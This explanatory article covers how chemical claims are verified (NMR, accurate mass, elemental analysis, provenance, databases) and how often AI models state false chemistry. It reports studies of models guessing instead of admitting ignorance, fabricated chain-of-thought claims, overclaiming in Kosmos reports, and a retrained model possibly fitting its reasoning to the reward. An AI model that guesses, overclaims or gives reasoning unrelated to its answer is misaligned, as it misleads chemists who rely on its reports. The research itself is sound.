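# Checking AI-generated chemistry: how claims, references and data are verified, and where verification fails

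## What evidence does a chemical claim need?

Most published chemistry consists of statements about particular substances: this white solid is a certain molecule, it is 98% pure, these two reagents give it in 85% yield, it kills a certain fungus. By long convention, a chemist who makes such a statement must have a measurement on a real sample to support it. AI systems now produce statements of the same form. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write procedures, cite papers and suggest molecules, while other models propose crystals or interpret spectra. This output does not come with a sample unless someone makes one. Checking it requires knowing what evidence a human chemist would need for the same claim, and where to look for that evidence.

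The best place to check a chemical claim is the primary record of the experiment: the instrument files, the laboratory notebook and the paper that first reported the result. Reviews, textbooks, databases and chatbot answers are less direct sources.

Chemists make five kinds of claim about a substance: what it is, how pure it is, how it was made and in what yield, what properties it has, and whether it is new. A record that settles one claim may be irrelevant to another. In an invented example, a student combines one millimole of an acid with one millimole of an amine and gets 270 milligrams of white solid, labelled "compound 12" in the notebook. The student believes it is N-[4-(4-fluorophenoxy)butyl]-4-methoxybenzamide. That molecule has two benzene rings joined by a chain, with a fluorine atom on one ring and a methoxy group (OCH3) on the other, and its formula is C18H20FNO3. The readings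 in this example are also invented, but the calculated values are correct.

### Identity

For molecules that dissolve, most of the evidence comes from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). The chemist puts a solution of the sample in a strong magnet and sends in a short radio pulse, which disturbs the magnetic nuclei of the hydrogen or carbon atoms. As the nuclei settle, they give off a faint radio signal that dies away within seconds. The spectrometer stores this signal, the free induction decay (FID), as the experiment's raw data file, meaning the file written before any processing. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform then separates the signal into its frequencies and produces a spectrum, a row of peaks. A peak's position depends on the atom's chemical surroundings. In a hydrogen spectrum, a peak's area is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it, and its splitting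 into finer lines depends on the hydrogens nearby.

In the proton NMR spectrum of compound 12, the methoxy group should give one sharp peak of area three near 3.8 parts per million. Its ring should give two signals, each of area two, because the methoxy group sits directly opposite the amide, which makes the ring symmetrical. If the methoxy group were one position over, the ring would give four signals, each of area one.

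NMR constrains how the atoms connect, often tightly, but the structure is still a proposal that somebody fits to the peaks, and a second structure may fit them too. *The value of universally available raw NMR data* (McAlpine, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares this to judging a Rubik's cube from one photograph, in which an unsolved cube can look solved. The paper cites calculations that disagreed with the reported NMR data for as many as 14% of nearly 100 published structures of sesquiterpenes, a family of natural products.

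Accurate mass tests only a compound's formula. A mass spectrometer gives the molecule an electric charge and measures its mass to about four decimal places. With one added proton, C18H20FNO3 should have a mass of 318.1500. If the student's instrument reads 318.1509, the two values differ by about three parts per million, within the limit of five that Longbottom and Morgan (2023) set in *Successful Completion of a Research Degree*, a Cambridge guide for experimental chemists. A match this close rules out most other formulas, but not other arrangements of the same atoms. For example, the version of compound 12 with its methoxy group shifted by one position has exactly the same mass.

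X-ray diffraction gives the most direct picture of a compound's structure. The atoms in a crystal scatter an X-ray beam into a pattern of spots, from which a crystallographer works out the atoms' positions. Compound 12 may never form a good enough crystal because its chain is floppy. Even a flawless structure describes only the crystal in the beam, and the rest of the batch could be something else. For solid materials such as battery oxides, chemists therefore also run powder diffraction on a larger portion of the sample and compare its peaks with those expected from the structure, though a claimed match can be hard to prove.

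How much of this a chemist must supply depends on the claim. For a known compound, Longbottom and Morgan accept a hydrogen NMR spectrum that agrees with the published one, plus a melting point if the compound is crystalline. For a novel compound, they want at least hydrogen and carbon NMR, an infrared spectrum and an accurate mass. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Experimental details and characterisation required for journal articles*, a product from an unusual reaction or a natural source needs stronger evidence than one from a standard reaction on an undisputed starting material. Compound 12 is an ordinary amide, so it needs relatively little evidence.

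### Purity

A sample can be the right substance and still be impure, and techniques that are good at identifying a substance are often poor at detecting impurities. Suppose 5% of the student's solid is table salt left over from washing. Salt contains no hydrogen or carbon, so neither NMR spectrum changes, and the accurate mass stays the same. The Royal Society of Chemistry warns authors that an accurate mass is not evidence of purity.

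Chromatography pushes a mixture through a column that holds back some components longer than others. The resulting trace, called a chromatogram, has a peak for each component the detector picks up. Chromatography is good at revealing leftover starting material, but it fails when two similar substances leave the column together, and common ultraviolet detectors would miss the salt.

Elemental analysis would detect 5% salt in compound 12. The analyst burns a weighed portion and works out the percentages of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen from the gases. The pure compound should contain 68.1% carbon, but with 5% salt it would contain 64.7%. Many referees ask for agreement within 0.4 percentage points, a limit whose origin nobody seems to know, as Katsnelson reported in *Chemists Debate the Value of Elemental Analysis* (2022). Rebecca Melen, Saurabh Chitnis and colleagues want a looser limit. They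 bought five organic compounds, confirmed them on Chitnis's own instrument and sent them to 17 facilities on three continents; about 16% of the carbon results and 14% of the nitrogen results fell outside the limit. Christian Kowol, Wolfgang Kandioller and colleagues in Vienna found the limit easy to meet and worry about results that are too good. In an estimated 5–10% of papers, most or all of the reported values lay within 0.1 points of theory, while freshly opened compounds on six instruments mostly deviated by 0.05 to 0.20.

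Both groups want authors to publish the underlying data, because commercial laboratories typically send back only three percentages. For anyone checking AI output, the missing data matter more than the exact limit. The three expected percentages follow from the formula by simple arithmetic, so a plausible "found" set takes seconds to invent.

### Preparation, yield and properties

A laboratory notebook records how somebody made a substance, including amounts, times, temperatures and what went wrong. Yield is the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the maximum the starting materials could give. If that maximum is one millimole of compound 12, which weighs 317 milligrams, then 270 milligrams is an 85% yield. If 5% of the solid is salt, the yield is only 81%. This is why Longbottom and Morgan accept a yield only for material of demonstrated purity.

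A notebook cannot show that the procedure works for anyone else. Repeating it in the same laboratory is a partial substitute for having others repeat it. The journal Organic Syntheses asks authors to report yields as a range over several runs, and a spread of more than 10% may prevent publication because it suggests an unidentified variable.

A claim about a property needs the file from that particular measurement. The weak point is whether the named substance produced the result. If compound 12 appears to kill a fungus, a trace of a far more potent impurity may be responsible, so any doubt about the compound's identity or purity also applies to the property claim. The Royal Society of Chemistry prefers battery capacities averaged over at least three cells, and for new catalysts it asks for a mass balance, an account of where all the starting material went.

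### Novelty

A claim that a compound is new needs a search of the earlier literature. The search can disprove the claim by finding an earlier report, but it cannot fully prove it, because an earlier report may use a different name, appear in a source the search did not cover, or give the wrong structure. The Royal Society of Chemistry also counts a compound as new if others have made it but did not adequately purify or characterise it, or assigned it the wrong composition.

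A search on the wrong structure fails too. Chemists reported HHCA as a new antifungal compound from a soil bacterium, and a patent followed in 2012. McAlpine and colleagues describe how the proposed structure was found to be wrong. The bacterium should have assembled the molecule's 18 carbon atoms from nine two-carbon units, but no arrangement of nine such units gave the proposed ring. The formula was correct, and a database search by formula instead of structure turned up pseudopyronine B, a known compound with identical NMR data.

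### From the instrument to the database

Someone who looks up a reported compound will almost never see its raw NMR signal, the free induction decay (FID). Several steps separate that signal from what the reader sees, and each discards some information.

The student's software first processes the FID into a spectrum, and its settings affect how much fine structure survives. The standard cautionary example is aquatolide, a plant product whose first published structure was wrong. The original report described several of its hydrogen signals as "multiplets", meaning splitting too tangled to read. Later analysts extracted seven separate couplings from such signals, using the raw files of re-isolated and synthetic material. The raw file, smaller than 200 kilobytes, held an almost complete picture of the molecule.

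The student then turns the spectrum into a figure and chooses which range to show. In the HHCA case, the published map linking hydrogens to carbons a few bonds away covered only carbon positions from 0 to 120 parts per million. It left out the region from 150 to 170, which could have settled the structure.

The figure goes into the supporting information, the file of procedures and characterisation data that a journal publishes with a chemistry paper, usually as a PDF. It appears beside a typed list of peaks, with entries such as "3.85 (s, 3H)" for the methoxy group. The list omits peak shapes and, very often, the small peaks that belong to impurities. It also doesn't link the result to a physical sample. Some laboratories record that link. The Mitchell Research Group's *Compound Characterization Checklist* (2019), a form from Illinois State University, has blanks for the notebook reference,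 the name of each NMR, infrared and mass-spectrum file, and the place where the sample is stored. This trail from a result back to the sample, instrument and person is called its provenance. According to ACS Axial, the American Chemical Society's site for authors, a free tool will bundle the FIDs, acquisition data and processing parameters with a machine-readable structure, though organic chemists seldom publish their raw files.

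The reference database, a curated collection of chemical facts, comes last. For crystal structures, the Royal Society of Chemistry requires authors to deposit the data with an automated check report, and curators add organic and metal-organic structures to the Cambridge Structural Database. By contrast, PubChem, the large public collection at the US National Institutes of Health, draws on more than 1,000 sources and covers 119 million compounds, according to *PubChem 2025 update* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). One compound record may combine deposits from several contributors with computed properties, according to *PubChem Data Types*. The values for a single property can disagree.

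Some databases contain hardly any measurements. The Materials Project, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculates its core data in-house. Berkeley Lab (2026) reports that the database covers more than 200,000 materials and uses calculations because experimental data exist for fewer than one percent of the compounds in the open literature. Calculated cell dimensions are typically 1–3% too large, and calculated band gaps, which govern how a solid conducts electricity and absorbs light, are too small. A program that checks an AI claim against such an entry is comparing one prediction with another, and it can reject a correct measured value.

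### Where AI output comes in

AI output can join this chain at almost any link, and it often arrives without the links before it.

- A language model writes text for a paper, a thesis or a web page, including procedures, peak lists and references to earlier work.
- A model reads published papers and fills a database. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models to construct an experimental NMR database*, did this for NMR data, which otherwise take slow manual work to extract. The numbers began as real measurements, so the danger is a miscopied value or one attached to the wrong molecule.
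- A model proposes a molecule, a reaction or a crystal that nobody has made. This is already happening at scale: since June 2026 the Materials Project's *Database Versions* page has listed 117,000 materials that originated with GNoME, Google DeepMind's crystal-predicting system.
- Software interprets an experiment, deciding what a spectrum or diffraction pattern means, sometimes as part of a robotic laboratory that also chooses the next run. Here a sample does exist, and the doubtful part is the reading of it.
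- An image generator or a spectrum simulator produces a picture that looks like a measurement. Declared as calculated, this is synthetic data and perfectly respectable. Presented as measured, it is fabricated data.

A mass measurement for compound 12 would be easy to fabricate. Someone could calculate the expected mass from the formula and add 0.0009 to produce a convincing instrument reading. A referee could not tell that number from a real one by looking at it.

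The routes also differ in how much evidence supports the output by the time it reaches a reader. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026), a review of work published up to early September 2026, ranks the evidence for AI systems in synthesis. Reproducing reactions from a held-out set of old records is the weakest. Next come checks of chemical validity, such as whether the atoms balance, then expert judgement of a proposed route, then an experiment that the system influenced and that was not in any benchmark. Confidence rises further when the product is properly characterised, and again when an independent group repeats the work. One of the review's examples ranks high on this scale. Chemma, a language model trained on reaction data, worked with chemists and an optimisation program to find conditions for a previously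 unreported coupling reaction within 15 runs, and the chemists isolated the product in 67% yield.

### What referees do

Journals send a manuscript to a few specialist referees, who read it and its supporting information and advise the editor. The referees check whether the evidence fits the claim, including whether the peaks match the structure, whether there is any proof of purity and whether the compound is new. At the Royal Society of Chemistry's journals, they may also see the unprocessed data if somebody asks for it. Referees rarely repeat the work. A well-known exception is Organic Syntheses, where a member of the editorial board has every procedure and all the characterisation data checked in the laboratory before publication, which the journal calls a "unique feature".

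For compound 12, an ordinary referee would have a paragraph of procedure, a typed list of peaks, a picture of two spectra and a mass. The sample and the raw NMR data (the FID) would stay in the student's laboratory.

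## How often do AI models state false chemistry?

Published error rates for language models run from about 2% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. The rates also depend on which model they tested, how obscure the facts were, and whether the model could look anything up.

### Why a fluent statement can be false

In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text. In post-training, its developers refine it, often to make it fabricate less. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false statements to both stages.

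Suppose somebody asks a model for the melting point of compound 12, the student's amide. The training text contains many melting points, so the model has learned that they are written as a range of a degree or two, probably somewhere between 50 and 250 °C. Both "112–114 °C" and "131–133 °C" fit this pattern. The molecule's structure gives a rough idea of the melting point at best, and no rule gives the exact number. Kalai and colleagues call facts like this arbitrary. Their example is a birthday, for which 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

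They make the argument precise by comparing two tasks: writing true statements, and sorting statements into true and false. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random, plausible false ones. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The two error rates are then linked:

err ≥ 2 × err(sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

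Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, |V| is the number of true statements, and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and is normally small after pretraining. If the model cannot tell the right melting point from the wrong ones, err(sorting) is close to one half and the bound on err approaches 100%. Spelling follows learnable patterns, so its sorting error is close to zero and the bound does not imply any mistakes.

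The bound for rare facts came earlier, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many the text left out. A model whose probabilities match the real frequencies will give those missing facts their proper weight, but it can't tell which possible answers are true.

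Neither paper tested chemistry, but chemistry has many facts of this kind. Aspirin's melting point is in many textbooks and catalogues. An ordinary research compound may appear in only one paper, with its data in the supporting information, and compound 12 appears nowhere. In how much has been published about them, most of PubChem's 119 million compounds are surely closer to compound 12 than to aspirin. A model has the least to go on for these compounds, and the wording of its answers doesn't show this. Molecular formulas are a partial exception, because a model can count the atoms in a structure instead of recalling the formula, and a program can check the result if a database holds the compound.

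The theory doesn't explain invented references, which are among the best-known failures of chatbots. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce them, because published works tend to appear more than once in the training text.

A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often discourages this because most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change how they score answers, and doubt that adding a few tests for fabrication will change much.

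### Guessing when the answer is unknown

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, does penalise wrong answers. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and a refusal counted as zero. The instructions to the model, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. At launch, all but three models still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

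The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Even a model that knows 90% of the answers has a rate of 100% if it guesses at the rest.

The figures for autumn 2026 come from three Artificial Analysis sources. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two OpenAI models in September, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covered a newer one on November 17, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the current rankings. "Effort" is a setting for how much work a model does before it answers.

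| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), September | maximum | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September | maximum | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), November | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), current | maximum | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), current | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), current | medium | 4% |

The Claude figure comes from the model's accuracy and net score. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, so out of 100 questions it gets 79 right and about 12 wrong, and leaves about 9 without a full answer. The 12 wrong answers are 57% of the 21 questions it doesn't get right. Rounding in the published scores could move this percentage by several points. The rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is also uncertain, because in October, between the two tests, Artificial Analysis dropped the questions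 that had become too easy.

Accuracy and declining to guess are separate abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the two most accurate models, in that order, but both guess on more than half of the questions they miss. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest guessing rate on the current list, at 8%. A model that often declines to answer may be better for looking up the melting point of an obscure compound, while the most accurate model is probably better for a textbook question.

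OpenAI's own numbers differ greatly from these. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. The page's rate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of available performance. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 51%, compared with OpenAI's 2%, so a rate is nearly useless without its definition.

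None of these figures is specific to chemistry. Science, engineering and mathematics make up one of the test's six domains. The questions also test what a model can recall without looking anything up, while chemists increasingly use models that can search.

### Reasoning that does not match the molecule

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and chemists can read and criticise this "chain of thought". In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) checked whether the statements in such reasoning are true of the molecules they describe.

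Four openly available models (Chem-R, ChemDFM-R, ether-0 and a version of DeepSeek-R1) each answered 16,107 questions across twelve tasks. Three of the tasks were turning a verbal description into a molecule, describing a given molecule, and proposing starting materials for a product. The other nine involved designing or editing molecules.

The checking program looked mainly for mentions of functional groups, which are small clusters of atoms, such as an amide or a carboxylic acid, that give a molecule its typical reactions. It used fixed rules to find each mention, including synonyms. RDKit, a standard chemistry program, then searched for the group's pattern of atoms and bonds in the molecule from the question, in the model's answer and, if the task had one, in the reference answer. The checking program counted a claim as fabricated only if the group was in none of the places the task allowed.

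A model asked to find starting materials for compound 12, for example, can mention a carboxylic acid without penalty, since the acid is one of the two things the student mixed. If the task is to describe compound 12 itself, which contains no acid, the same mention counts as fabricated. This can be unfair, because a model might correctly remark that the amide comes from an acid, and the filter for such remarks ran only on the task of turning descriptions into molecules.

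One of the researchers, who had chemical expertise, audited 257 of the extracted claims without knowing which model had written them or what the program had decided, and confirmed 249 (96.9%). The program therefore rarely misread what a model had written. Nobody counted all the claims in the reasoning by hand, so the audit doesn't show how many the program missed. The program never scored claims outside its vocabulary, such as most statements about how a reaction proceeds.

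Even the best of the four released models fabricated about 14% of its checkable claims. Li and colleagues followed Chem-R through its training to see where the fabrication began. The general-purpose model it was built from, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fabricated 34.7% of its checkable claims. Training on chemistry examples with written reasoning lowered the rate to 22.1%. A further round that rewarded only correct answers produced the released Chem-R, which fabricated 22.6%, so that round did not make the reasoning more truthful.

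Fabrication also had almost no connection with whether the answer was right when Chem-R turned 3,300 descriptions into molecules (the correlation was below 0.02). Chem-R got the exact molecule 41% of the time. In 28% of responses the answer was right with no detected fabrication in the reasoning, and in another 13% it was right with at least one, so about 31% of the correct answers came with a false claim about the chemistry. In one case, Chem-R's reasoning described nitrogen atoms, though the correct molecule it gave contains none.

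Based on these figures, Chem-R's answer has a 41% chance of being right before a reader checks the reasoning. That chance rises to roughly 43% if every functional group in the reasoning checks out, and falls to roughly 37% if one is invented. A chemist who accepts or rejects answers on this basis will do little better than one who ignores the reasoning. Checking the proposed molecule against the question is more useful.

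Li and colleagues explained the mismatch with a test on 669 questions that Chem-R had answered correctly. They edited either the model's reasoning or the question, then had the model answer again. Replacing functional groups in the reasoning with wrong ones made 34 answers wrong, while the same kind of change to the question made 276 wrong. The model's answers evidently depended on the question and only a little on the functional groups named in its reasoning.

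The reasoning did affect the answers, however. Swapping in the reasoning from a different molecule changed about 30% of the correct answers. The partial structures that the model writes in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text, seem to matter most. Compound 12, for instance, is COc1ccc(cc1)C(=O)NCCCCOc1ccc(F)cc1. Replacing such a draft with a valid but wrong structure spoiled 11.4% of Chem-R's answers, while substituting wrong functional groups spoiled 5.7% in the same set of responses. The readable sentences mattered least. ChemDFM-R hardly ever writes such drafts, and the evidence about what it relies on instead is weaker.

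Consistent answers and longer reasoning were not reliable signs of truthfulness either. When the researchers asked each question ten times, models whose answers varied less did not fabricate less. The model that wrote the most was the least truthful.

Li and colleagues reduced fabrication by training Chem-R further, giving credit for a correct answer only when the program found no fabricated claim in the reasoning. The share of fabricated claims fell to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of performance. But this result comes from a single training run, and the same program supplied the reward and measured the improvement. The new model also wrote its complete answer into the reasoning more often, in 22% of cases instead of 14%. It may have learned to settle on a structure early and then describe it, rather than reason truthfully towards one.

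The models in this study are small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and the rates don't carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The method would work wherever a developer shows the full reasoning. Li and colleagues did not test whether false claims lead chemists into bad decisions, but they describe that as a plausible risk.

### Reports by AI research systems

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a data set and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis code. To measure the reports' accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, gave expert scientists 102 statements from three reports. Without seeing the code or papers behind each statement, the experts had to reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

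They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements from data analysis, 82.1% for statements from the literature, and only 57.9% for statements that interpreted or combined results.

The sample is small. The percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With only 19 statements in the last group, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The procedure may also have slightly inflated the percentages. When an expert was unsure because a statement was badly worded, the researchers clarified it and asked again, but an ordinary reader of a report doesn't get that help.

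Still, the gap between analysis and interpretation fits the evaluators' observation that Kosmos tends to claim too much. Mitchener and colleagues think it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically important ones. An average report has three or four narratives of about 25 claims each, so at these rates a reader should expect some 15 to 20 unsupported claims, disproportionately among the conclusions. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automatic method that reliably finds such claims.

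Most of this work was biomedical, though one run concerned solar cell manufacturing. The audit dates from November 2025, and systems built on newer models may well do better.

### What tools change

Kosmos is a tool-using system, in which the language model runs inside software that lets it search, execute code and revise its plan. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two early systems of this kind in chemistry. Coscientist combined language models with internet search, code execution and laboratory automation, and ChemCrow connected a model to specialist chemistry software.

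Searching is the obvious remedy for errors about rare compounds. A model is very unlikely to recall a melting point that appears in only one paper, but it can easily copy the value if the search finds that paper. It can still search for the wrong compound. "DMF" usually means dimethylformamide, a common solvent, but some papers use it for dimethylfuran. A model that picks the wrong meaning will retrieve the correct boiling point for the wrong liquid, about 93 °C instead of 153 °C. The source can also be wrong. Anyone who looked up HHCA before its correction would have found a structure that does not exist.

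An AI system can also choose the wrong tool. If a chemist asks for the measured band gap of an oxide and the system queries the Materials Project instead of a collection of measurements, it will return a calculated gap that is probably too small, and the answer will still look well sourced.

The right tool helps only if the model interprets its output correctly. For compound 12, the mass spectrometer gave 318.1509, the mass of the molecule plus one proton. A system that mistakes this for the mass of the molecule will search for a formula about one mass unit too heavy, and may well find a wrong one that fits.

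The hardest errors to spot occur when each step is valid but the sequence is wrong. Suppose a system calculates a student's yield as 85%, then runs a purity test, correctly finds 5% salt, and reports both numbers. It should have corrected the yield for the salt.

Kosmos made a subtler mistake of this sort when it analyzed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice. Its analysis indicated that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. To rule out the possibility that the brains were making new nucleotides from scratch, it looked for a correlation between the raw materials and the products and found no strong one. The calculation was sound, but the data showed only how much of each substance was present at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues point out that settling the question would require measuring how fast the substances were being made.

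Errors also accumulate over a long chain of steps. If a conclusion rests on three analyses, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 62% of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, so this is only a rough guide. Because errors accumulate, the error rate depends on the whole system, not only on the language model. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about successes, arguing that a synthesis route found with the help of a planning program should not be credited to the language model alone. Likewise, the 4% and 59% that Artificial Analysis measured for models on their own cannot predict how often the same models will be wrong inside a laboratory's software.

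## Can AI answers be checked automatically against chemical databases?

Some AI answers can be checked automatically. A program called a verifier can look up a compound in PubChem and compare the listed formula with the one a language model gave. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that also passes the correct value back to the model, which then answers again. The models usually accepted the correction, and most of the remaining errors were ones the verifier did not detect.

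### From claim to correction

Ampicillin, an antibiotic, has the formula C16H19N3O4S. Suppose a model gives it as C16H17N3O4S, which is the formula of cephalexin, a related antibiotic. The program would handle this error in five steps.

1. It extracts the claim. The program searches the model's text for strings that look like formulas, SMILES, crystal symmetries or numbers with units, and attaches each one to the nearest name. Here it records C16H17N3O4S for ampicillin.
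2. It runs the cheapest test that can settle the matter. The first test needs no database: a formula or SMILES string must be properly written and chemically possible. Next come identity look-ups, such as the formula in PubChem. Numerical properties come last, from tables in the Materials Project and in a database of small molecules at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
3. It flags a mismatch. A formula has to match exactly. A number may differ from the reference within a set tolerance.
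4. It returns the reference value, in this case C16H19N3O4S.
5. The model writes a new answer with that value in front of it.

The first test settled 41% of the checkable claims, identity look-ups 49%, and the tables the other 10%. The program could also run a quantum-mechanical calculation as a last resort, but no claim needed one. Fixed rules decide every case, so a person can trace any flag to a database record or a rule.

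### What the check did for formulas

Polat and colleagues asked four models 528 questions about molecules and crystals, three times each. The questions specified conditions such as the crystal form and covered compounds ranging from famous to recently reported. The researchers decided on the correct answers before grading. They also scored the uncorrected answers directly against the databases, because scoring them with the verifier would have hidden any error it could not detect.

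Without the verifier, the models got no formulas wrong for the best-known compounds and 58% wrong for the most recent ones. They invented formulas most often for new drugs such as lenacapavir and sotorasib. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts, since new drugs have had little time to appear in training text.

In 444 cases, a model gave a readable formula both with and without the verifier. Among these, the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% (about 98) without the verifier to 4% (about 18) with it. With the verifier, 86 wrong formulas became right and 6 right ones became wrong.

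| Model | Wrong formulas without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers publish the models for download, account for nearly all of the improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had few wrong formulas to fix, but they may benefit on harder facts. When Polat and colleagues asked for the half-lives of 63 isotopes, some of them exotic, the share of right answers rose from 88% to 99% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 93% for GPT-5.5. The researchers call these gains suggestive because neither holds up fully after correction for the number of statistical tests.

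### Looking up everything instead

A simpler system looks up the compound for every question and adds the facts to the prompt. The verifier looks up a reference only after it has flagged something, which happened on about 32 of every 100 formula questions, so it needed 3.2 times fewer look-ups. It needed 6.2 times fewer for formation energies and 8.4 times fewer for crystal symmetries.

Polat and colleagues report that the verifier also gave better answers, but this depends on which version of the simpler system it is compared with. In their main comparison, they gave the models the correct facts and let them answer freely, and 43% of the answers were wrong or contained no formula that the program could read, compared with 25% for the verifier. Most of that gap comes from how the program reads text. In 65% of the unreadable answers, the correct formula was present but not in a form that the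 program could attach to the compound.

A second version, described in the paper's supplement, did much better. A program searched PubChem for each compound when the question was asked and found all 141 of them. The models then gave no readable formula 4.8% of the time, and only 0.2% of the formulas they gave were wrong. In total, about 5% of answers were wrong or missing, a fifth of the rate with the verifier. Looking up the formula of a compound named in the question every time was clearly better than doing so only after a flag.

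Putting the facts into every prompt was probably cheaper as well, because PubChem look-ups are free and a second attempt by the model costs money. Polat and colleagues estimate that their full set of questions cost $26 this way and $46 with the verifier. However, the verifier can check compounds that the model brings up partway through an answer, which nobody could have looked up beforehand. These comparisons don't measure that advantage.

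### Detection and repair

Polat and colleagues break down the effect of the loop with one equation:

e1 = e0(1 − rd·rp) + (1 − e0)·φ·ρ

- e0 is the share of the model's stated values that are wrong before correction, and e1 is the share that are wrong afterwards.
- rd is the detection recall, the share of wrong values that the program flags during the run.
- rp is the repair rate, the share of those flagged errors that become right once the model sees the reference value.
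- φ is the false-positive rate, the share of correct values that the program flags by mistake.
- ρ is the share of those mistaken flags after which the model replaces a right value with a wrong one.

The first term counts errors that stay errors, because the program missed them or the repair failed. The second counts new errors that the loop creates. For molecular formulas, e0 was 0.22, rd was 0.82 and rp was 0.97. Leaving out the small second term gives

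e1 = 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.22 × 0.205 = 0.045

Of 100 stated formulas, 22 start out wrong. The program flags 18, the model repairs between 17 and 18, and about 4.5 remain wrong. In the experiment, 4% remained wrong. The close match is unsurprising, because the equation is true by definition for any loop of this kind and the rates come from the same experiment. The equation is useful for showing which rate limits the loop.

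That rate is detection recall, which ranged from 19% to 94% across types of claim. The models repaired between 80% and 97% of flagged errors for every type.

Recall was lowest for formation energy, the energy that a compound releases or absorbs when it forms from its elements. It was 7% at first and reached 19% only after the researchers added a dedicated detector. The error rate fell from 31% to 24%. If recall had been 82%, as it was for formulas, and repair rates had stayed the same, the equation would put the error rate between 6% and 11%. Qwen3-235B did worst, getting 59% of its formation energies wrong. The program flagged none of its 57 errors, so the model had nothing to repair.

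Even the fall to 24% may be only partly due to the verifier. At a 19% detection rate, it would have flagged about 22 of the 116 wrong formation energies in the models' uncorrected answers, so its flags can't account for all 45 wrong values that became right. Another 18 values went from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers compared a single uncorrected run with the majority verdict of three corrected ones.

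Polat and colleagues added a second detector that asks a model the same question several times and flags the claim if the answers disagree. Recall for formation energy rose to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The models' answers for formation energy vary from one attempt to the next whether or not the first one was right. For Claude Sonnet 5, the detector flagged 94% of all the values, including 94% of the correct ones. The detector also provided no reference value, so the models tried again, and only 46% of the new answers were right. Polat and colleagues suggest attaching a reference value to such flags but have not yet tested this.

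When the models received the correct formation energy in advance and were told to restate it, only 1% of the answers were wrong or missing, compared with 33% for the verifier. The difficulty was therefore in getting a reference value to the models, since they had no trouble using one.

The verifier's flags are also often wrong. In a separate test on stored answers, it caught 92% of the wrong formulas, but only 51% of its flags were justified. A second language model, judging without tools, caught 71% of the wrong formulas, and 86% of its flags were justified. Inside the loop, false alarms on formulas did little damage because the model usually gave the right formula again. They do more harm where the model hardly ever errs, since the loop has almost nothing to correct. On a set of physical constants, the loop lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 100% to 94% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 100% to 97%.

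### Asking the model to check itself

Polat and colleagues found that having models review their own answers without a database, a much simpler method, did not help. When a model criticised and revised its answer, errors in formulas and crystal symmetries changed by at most one percentage point. Errors in formation energy rose from 31% to 38%, because the models corrected 35 wrong values but made 55 correct ones wrong.

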